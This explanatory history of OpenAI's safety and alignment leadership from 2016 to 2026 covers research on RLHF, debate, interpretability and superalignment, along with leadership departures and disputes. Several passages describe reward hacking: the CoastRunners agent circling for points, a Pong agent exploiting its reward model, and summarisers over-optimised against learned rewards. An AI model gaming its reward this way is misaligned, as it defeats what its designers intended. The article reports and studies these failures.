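# Who has led alignment and safety research at OpenAI, 2016–2026

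## The first safety and alignment leads, 2016–2021

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. According to the broadcaster DW, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several other entrepreneurs founded it as a nonprofit in 2015, and it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In 2016 it was a small research laboratory in San Francisco with no products. Much of its work was in reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its long-term aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do.

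"Safety" later came to cover four kinds of work at OpenAI. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than their supervisors. Product safeguards are the filters, tests and monitoring that limit harm from models already in use. Catastrophic-risk assessment tests whether a model could help cause a disaster, such as a biological attack. Policy work deals with governments, the public and the effects of AI on society. Before 2021 nearly all of OpenAI's safety staff did alignment research, alongside a smaller policy group. Safeguards became urgent only in 2020, when the company began selling access to its language model GPT-3.

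### Dario Amodei and the safety team

Dario Amodei came to OpenAI from Google in mid-2016. Shortly before the move, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became the agenda for much of the early work. Three of the co-authors, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and John Schulman, also later led safety or alignment research at OpenAI.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" examined how an ordinary learning system might cause accidents, leaving aside speculation about far-off superintelligence. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (a harmful side effect), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees one ("reward hacking"). The robot might also experiment with a wet mop near an electrical outlet, or carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. The fifth problem was "scalable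 oversight", or how to train a system when checking its work is too slow or expensive to do every time. OpenAI's alignment researchers worked on this problem more than any other.

At OpenAI, Amodei led a small safety team that ran experiments based on the agenda. In December 2016 he and Jack Clark, who later ran the company's policy work, described one of them in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent still scored about 20 percent higher than human players. The designers wanted it to win races, but the points rewarded it for hitting targets.

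Amodei's job then grew well beyond safety, and by the time he left he was vice president of research. OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and with setting the direction of research jointly with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. So the founder of the safety team also directed the work that made OpenAI's models more capable. His sister Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy when she left.

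OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, with warm words from both sides. The announcement quoted Amodei telling staff that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. It said he and a handful of colleagues were starting a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". That project became Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI named no new head of safety. Mira Murati became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called making AI safer "a key part of Mira's new role".

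### Why Amodei left

Amodei's later explanations are much harsher than his farewell. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* summarises an interview in which he said he left because he had lost trust in the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreement. He said that although he led the GPT-3 project, people above him made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and how to release models. He called it futile to work for "someone whose motivations are not sincere". In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there is no point arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

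Journalists have corroborated this account but also reported a good deal that it leaves out. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao traces the split to a fundamental disagreement between Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's other executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. In *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, Rogelberg (2025) attributes the split partly to concern that OpenAI was putting commercial success before safety.

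Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, she found plenty of evidence for the safety motive, along with personal slights and power struggles, above all between Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* describes an early quarrel over Brockman's idea of raising funds by selling access to AGI, with Russia and China among the possible buyers. Hvylya's *Shouting matches and power plays*, drawing on the same investigation, reports that Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback. A third executive, called in to confirm this, knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having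 made the accusation, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* includes questions about a memo he wrote for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. In the memo, he faulted Altman for taking no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. When asked whether Amodei's conditions were fair, Sutskever said his overall sense was that they were not and that Altman should have rejected them outright, but he also said he didn't know precisely what they were. He was not a neutral witness, since his own memo filed the episode under "Dario versus Greg, Ilya".

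The trial in spring 2026 added less. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, described a staff meeting at which he had called Musk's rush towards AGI reckless and Musk had called him a jackass. Amodei and a colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass on its base, engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety", The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The story is decent evidence that Amodei cared about safety at OpenAI years before he had a rival company to promote, but it has no bearing on his dispute with Altman. Musk's lawyer did question Altman on the stand about accusations Amodei had made against him, according to the news site Parameter. Altman disputed testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Fortune (2026) reported. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury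 rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it never had to decide why Amodei left.

The safety explanation and the power-struggle explanation are more compatible than the people who offer them suggest. Amodei complained that others controlled governance, safety studies and releases, and running all of research would have given him more say over those things. The public evidence doesn't show whether he wanted control only for the sake of safety or also for its own sake, and most of that evidence comes from people with a stake in one company or the other.

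### Paul Christiano and learning from human preferences

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, after a doctorate in learning theory at Berkeley. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and whose board he has since joined, says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. On MATS's *Paul Christiano* page, he describes his role more narrowly, saying he "ran the language model alignment team". Filan (2021), introducing an interview with him, wrote that he "eventually" ran that team. The Foundation's wording probably oversimplifies the early years, because other people led safety groups alongside his.

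His main contribution was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a score learned from people's choices between pairs of its outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work with a practical amount of human feedback. The paper was a joint project with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where Jan Leike then worked. Amodei was its senior OpenAI author, and Christiano led the research, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page.

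The paper starts from the problem seen in CoastRunners. For many tasks, people can't write down a reward that captures what they want, though they would recognise good behaviour. Having a person score everything the agent does is impractical, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict human judgments, and used it for nearly all the scoring.

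The procedure has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment. The software cuts short clips from the record, one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
2. The reward model learns to predict these choices. It assigns a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up.
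3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible. Its new behaviour supplies new clips for the person to compare.

The link between the scores and the human choices is a formula for the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

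Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, *o* is what the agent observes at each moment *t*, *a* is the action it takes, and *r̂* is the reward model's estimate of how good that moment is. Only the difference between the two clips' totals matters. If the totals are equal, the formula gives clip 1 a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95 percent. Chess ratings similarly convert a rating gap into a chance of winning. Training adjusts *r̂* to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so that one careless click would not distort the scores. To make better use of human attention, they trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although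 this hurt performance in some tasks.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for this behaviour by hand. Hopper learned it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so this result alone does not show that outsiders could teach the robot as quickly.

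Other experiments used outside contractors, who received one or two sentences of instruction and took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 judgments cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

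They also found a kind of failure that *Concrete Problems* had described. A reward model is also a stand-in for what people want, and an agent that optimises hard against it will exploit its weak spots. This happened when they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies. Fresh feedback during training largely prevented this.

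Christiano's team then applied the method to language. An early attempt in 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, produced summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, partly because the people comparing summaries rewarded copying. For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, including Amodei and Christiano, put much more care into instructing labellers and checking their work. The team first trained GPT-style models to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labellers then compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to tune the summariser by reinforcement learning. The score included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which kept the text from degenerating into odd phrasing that the reward model overrated.

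In 61 percent of comparisons, people preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the ones Reddit users had written. For a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation, the figure was 43 percent. The method still had the weakness seen in Pong. When the team loosened the penalty and optimised further, the predicted reward kept rising while human readers liked the summaries less and less. After Christiano left, OpenAI used the same method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

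Christiano left in early 2021. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote on 27 April that he was now working full-time on the Alignment Research Center, a new nonprofit for "intent alignment", which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. He thus gave the new work as his reason for leaving. The centre's early output was mostly theory, whereas he had run experiments at OpenAI. He left within weeks of Amodei but did not join Anthropic, so his departure is better counted separately from that walkout. A successor was already in place. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered what alignment research the company had left, and another replied that Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team.

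### Geoffrey Irving and debate

RLHF depends on a person being able to tell which of two outputs is better. Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety group at OpenAI called the Reflection team, worked on what to do when the person cannot. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), he, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, so that a judge who could not answer the question alone could still pick the honest side.

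The paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge of limited ability can settle far harder questions by watching two perfect debaters than by checking a single answer. Its experiment was much more modest, with an image classifier as the judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two competing debaters chose them. The test used no human judges, and in 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the open question was how well real people would judge debates. Irving moved to DeepMind that year and continued the work there.

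### Chris Olah and the Clarity team

Olah joined OpenAI from Google in 2018 and led its interpretability group, the Clarity team. Interpretability is research on what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Olah wanted to know how a system produces its outputs, which people can't learn by judging the outputs alone.

The team's central publication was *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), a study of InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The researchers first worked out what each artificial neuron they studied responds to, by generating images that activate it as strongly as possible and collecting real photographs that do the same. They called what a neuron responds to, such as a wheel or a curve at a certain angle, a "feature". They then examined the connection strengths between neurons in neighbouring layers to see how simple features combine into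 complex ones. They called a group of features connected in this way a "circuit".

In one circuit, neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels feed into a neuron that detects cars. Windows raise the car neuron's activity when they appear in the upper part of its view and lower it when they appear at the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. A person can read these connection strengths as a crude picture of a car. The team tested the approach more severely on curve detectors. In a follow-up article, *Curve Circuits*, they set the connection strengths by hand according to their own explanation and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

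The team's method of interpreting one neuron at a time didn't work for many neurons, because they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team had also examined only a tiny part of one vision network, by hand, when OpenAI's future clearly lay with language models hundreds of times larger.

Olah left at the end of 2020, around the same time as Amodei and Clark, and co-founded Anthropic. He continued the circuits programme there, applying it to language models. OpenAI later resumed interpretability research under other leads.

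## Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, 2021–2024

Jan Leike joined OpenAI from DeepMind in early 2021 and took over alignment research as Christiano was leaving. He had co-written the 2017 paper on RLHF. Within about a year, his team had applied the method to GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling, and alignment research became part of the company's main product.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues retrained it with RLHF to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). According to the paper, Leike and Ryan Lowe led the team.

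OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test. They wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some from OpenAI's customers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings for RLHF.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted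 to be respectful, but it did no better on tests of social bias.

These results mostly measure what one group of contractors liked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method fits a model to the preferences of its labellers and researchers, not to "human values" in general. But they found that labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The method required only about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI's customers preferred the resulting model, although some found it less creative.

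### The plan for AI to supervise AI

Leike wrote *Our approach to alignment research* with Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, and it set the team's direction from August 2022. Like Irving's debate proposal, it started from the limits of human judgment in RLHF. A person who can't find the flaws in a large program or a scientific paper may reward a model for sounding right.

The plan had three parts: OpenAI would keep training models on human feedback, train models to help people judge difficult work, and eventually have AI systems do alignment research. Some early evidence supported the second part. People checking summaries found 50 percent more flaws on average when a model wrote critical comments on those summaries. The third part rested on the belief that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers could spend their time reviewing the AI systems' work.

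Leike and his co-authors listed serious objections to their own plan. An AI assistant that helps judge other systems could amplify its own subtle errors. The least capable model that could usefully do alignment research might already be dangerous if misaligned, in which case researchers would have to solve alignment before they could safely use the model to work on it. They also wrote that OpenAI was "currently underinvested" in interpretability, less than two years after Olah's team had left.

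### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI turned the plan into a large programme with a four-year deadline. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Sutskever, the chief scientist, made this his main research focus and led the team with Leike. Leike said in a post that most of the earlier alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Other teams remained responsible for the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

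The first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI described three steps towards this:

1. Train the system on tasks that people can't judge alone, by using other AI systems to help with the judging and by studying how a model carries what it learns over to tasks nobody can check.
2. Examine the result by automatically searching for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
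3. Deliberately train misaligned models, and see whether these checks catch them.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In a 2023 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027. OpenAI's own test of success was whether it could convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

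### Weak supervisors and strong students

The team's best-known experiment appeared in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. Nobody can yet observe people supervising a superintelligence, so they studied a small model supervising a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model might copy the mistakes, or it might already be able to do the task from its earlier training, so that even poor labels would be enough to bring out that ability.

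To measure the outcome, they compared the large student with its small teacher and with a "ceiling", the same large model trained on correct answers:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the ceiling is 90 percent. A student that scores 75 percent has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

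On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80 percent by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded confident predictions. The term made the student more likely to keep its own answer when a label was doubtful.

The results were much weaker on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to OpenAI's actual alignment work. No method worked well in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models. They also gave two reasons their test may have been too easy. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by competent humans, so it had already seen examples of the skills it needed, but a superhuman model may have seen no examples of its best abilities. A future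 model may also be very good at imitating human errors, while GPT-4 had little practice at imitating a small model's errors.

### Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4

Superalignment also revived the interpretability research that had lapsed when Olah left. The problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated things was still unsolved. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate the work by having GPT-4 test written explanations of what parts of a language model respond to. The scoring was too generous. For example, the explanation that one feature responded to every "stop" scored highly, even though the feature responded only to the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop".

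Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took a different approach, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere were also pursuing. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of ingredients taken from a very long menu. Ideally each ingredient, or "latent", stands for one recognisable concept. The version in the paper works as follows:

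$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here *x* is the model's activity at one layer, written as a list of numbers. The first formula scores every latent, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second uses those few latents to compute *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training adjusts the *W* and *b* terms to bring *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Earlier versions used a penalty to keep most scores at zero, which also shrank the scores that remained. Fixing *k* avoids this shrinkage.

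The team trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Many latents in large autoencoders stop responding to any input, and in the team's tests up to 90 percent did so when nothing was done to prevent it. Two changes to the training cut the share to 7 percent in the largest autoencoder.

To find out how much the autoencoder missed, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activity at that layer with the rebuilt version. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on a measure then in common use, but that measure compares it with erasing the layer's activity altogether, and almost any reconstruction does better than that. The method worked on a leading commercial model but left out much of what the model was using. By the time the paper came out in June 2024, two of its authors, Sutskever and Leike,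 had left OpenAI and their team no longer existed.

### Sutskever and the removal of Altman

Sutskever also sat on OpenAI's board, and on 17 November 2023 he voted with three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, to dismiss Altman. In his 2025 deposition he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

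The independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear.

The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that some of the memo's evidence was thin. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, by then chief technology officer. One section accused Altman of misleading her about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever admitted that he knew of this only second-hand and had not spoken to the lawyer involved. He said it hadn't occurred to him to talk to the people named in the memo. He called the board of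 directors' process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

Safety was only part of the board's case. Toner testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, Fortune reported. The staff revolted, and within three days Sutskever said he "deeply regretted" his part and threatened to resign unless the board did (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

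That weekend the remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's first safety lead, joined a call about it. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" with the idea, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

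Sutskever gave a consistent account at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said he had wanted Altman gone, but then backed his return because he "didn't want [the company] to be destroyed", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He also said that Altman's conduct did not help the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His criticism helped the side suing OpenAI when he owned about $7 billion of the company. It is easier to believe because it went against his financial interest, though he was also defending his own conduct.

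### Two resignations

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike followed within hours with a post that said "I resigned". Their explanations were very different. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that Sutskever called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". He endorsed Altman, Brockman, Murati and his successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

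Three days later Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point", according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That week OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, ten months into its planned four years, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

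Sutskever's praise for the chief executive in his farewell is hard to reconcile with his memo of six months earlier, in which he called the same man a habitual liar. In the deposition he said he left because he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He announced that company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and told the lawyers that its purpose was "a new and different kind of research". His account may well be true, but it doesn't explain the praise. Departing staff who criticised OpenAI at the time risked losing valuable shares, so a friendly farewell from those months is weak evidence that the person was content.

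### The 20 percent pledge

Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest to check. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised share. The team drew on an ordinary budget that the company reset each quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions.

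Five sources said access got worse after the fight over Altman. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. A sixth source said the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, but the sixth source's makes it harder to explain the shortage as revenge for the failed attempt to remove Altman.

In a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's 2026 newsletter *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that four people who worked on or closely with the team said it received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of the team's share was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputed.

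The two percentages are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and never told the team how to count this. If it meant 5 percent a year, and its total computing power had since doubled, the team would have been due 2.5 percent of the new total, and the shortfall would have been much smaller than the two percentages suggest. OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the power near the end of the four years.

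When Leike complained to Murati, however, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike later told Farrow and Marantz that the announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike's posts, thanking him and writing that OpenAI's safety efforts had to keep rising with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted tight feedback, rigorous testing and lessons from real use, emphasising models under development over theories about distant ones. There is a reasonable case for that approach, based partly on Leike's own InstructGPT work. But they did not address his complaint about computing power, on which the evidence favours Leike. That evidence comes mostly from anonymous insiders, some of whom may have spoken to both publications.

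When news broke in February 2024 that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture, he assured staff that the safety teams had been "looped in". According to the New Yorker, Leike messaged Altman, urging him not to falsely suggest that those teams had approved the venture.

### Firings, resignations and exit terms

The losses began in April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who both co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper. The Information first reported that they were fired over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner has said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that a memo he sent the board about poor security also counted against him.

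Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned the same month. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". In August he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the long-term safety of AGI remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described the departures as people "individually giving up" and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial.

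Kokotajlo's figure is one former employee's count, and it depends on whom he regarded as a safety researcher. He also said he could not speak for everyone's reasons, and that some people still at OpenAI were doing similar work on other teams. The weak-to-strong paper's author list is a firmer but narrower measure. At least seven of its twelve authors had left by the end of August: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October.

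Few of those leaving could speak freely, because OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from criticising the company or acknowledging the ban. Anyone who broke the agreement or refused to sign it could lose shares they had already earned. After Vox revealed the terms in May, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was rewriting the paperwork. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares, which made his claim of ignorance harder to accept.

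### John Schulman's three months

When OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, it put Schulman in charge of alignment research. He was a co-founder who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2022 plan, and had played a large part in launching ChatGPT. He held the post only until early August, too short a time to establish a research programme of his own.

Schulman then left for Anthropic, as Leike had. He wrote that he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*. Unlike Leike, he said that a lack of support for alignment research was not the reason. Altman called him "a brilliant researcher" and a great friend. In February 2025, after only about six months at Anthropic, Schulman became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up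 that Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI.

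## Heads of safeguards, catastrophic risk and policy, 2022–2025

OpenAI's alignment researchers worked mainly on how to train models. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, the company also needed staff to police misuse, test for catastrophic risks and decide what its models should and should not say. It gave these jobs to separate teams. None of the first four heads of safeguards and catastrophic risk stayed in the job for two years.

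### Dave Willner and trust and safety

Dave Willner wrote Facebook's first systematic content policies and later built a team for similar work at Airbnb. He started at OpenAI as a consultant and became its first head of trust and safety, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. "Trust and safety" is the social media industry's term for writing and enforcing rules for users. He took the post in February 2022 (NDTV, *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down*, 2023), nine months before ChatGPT came out.

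Willner stepped down in July 2023 for family reasons. In his farewell post, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*, he wrote that OpenAI was in a "high-intensity phase" and so were his children, and that he had to "prioritize one or the other". The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over possible harm to consumers at the time, but Willner didn't mention the investigation, and there is no sign that it led him to leave. He later co-founded Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

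Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) reported that Mira Murati ran the team in the interim and Willner stayed on as an adviser until the end of the year. OpenAI then gave up looking for a successor. It replaced Willner's division with three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which cites The Information. Only Safety Systems was really a replacement, because OpenAI had announced Superalignment before Willner left, and neither that team nor Preparedness dealt with everyday misuse.

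### Lilian Weng and Safety Systems

Lilian Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 and first worked on robotics. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, she built Safety Systems, the organisation that develops and tests safeguards for models in use. It had four parts. Engineers built filters and monitoring into the products, and model safety researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests. A "safety reasoning" group looked for new risks and tried to improve the models' own judgment about them. A human–AI interaction group wrote policies that both models and human labellers could follow. "Platform safety" teams took over Willner's old job of enforcing the rules on users. OpenAI (2025) said these teams passed what they learned back to the researchers.

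OpenAI made Weng vice president of research and safety in August 2024, the month Schulman left. By then Safety Systems had more than 80 people, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*. Superalignment had about 25 when OpenAI broke it up. The difference fits the priority Altman and Brockman had defended in their reply to Leike, making real products safe and learning from their use.

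Three months after her promotion, Weng announced that she would leave OpenAI on 15 November. She wrote that she felt "ready to reset and explore something new" and was very confident in her team, according to AI News' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. OpenAI had by then promised to rewrite the exit terms that kept departing staff quiet, so her positive remarks are slightly more credible than Sutskever's. She later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati and others. WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke took over Safety Systems.

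### Aleksander Mądry and Preparedness

In October 2023 OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its job was to measure whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm and to forecast when they might. To find dangers it had not thought of, the team held a public competition and gave $25,000 in credits to each of ten winners. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis and crashing planes by interfering with radio signals. About 70 percent of entrants stressed that models could make malicious people more persuasive.

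In his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a US Senate forum that December, Mądry proposed moving the debate from "hypothetical scenarios" to measurements and predictions based on data. "We really need to have science," he said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). His preparedness team's main product, the Preparedness Framework, came out on 18 December.

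### How the Preparedness Framework works

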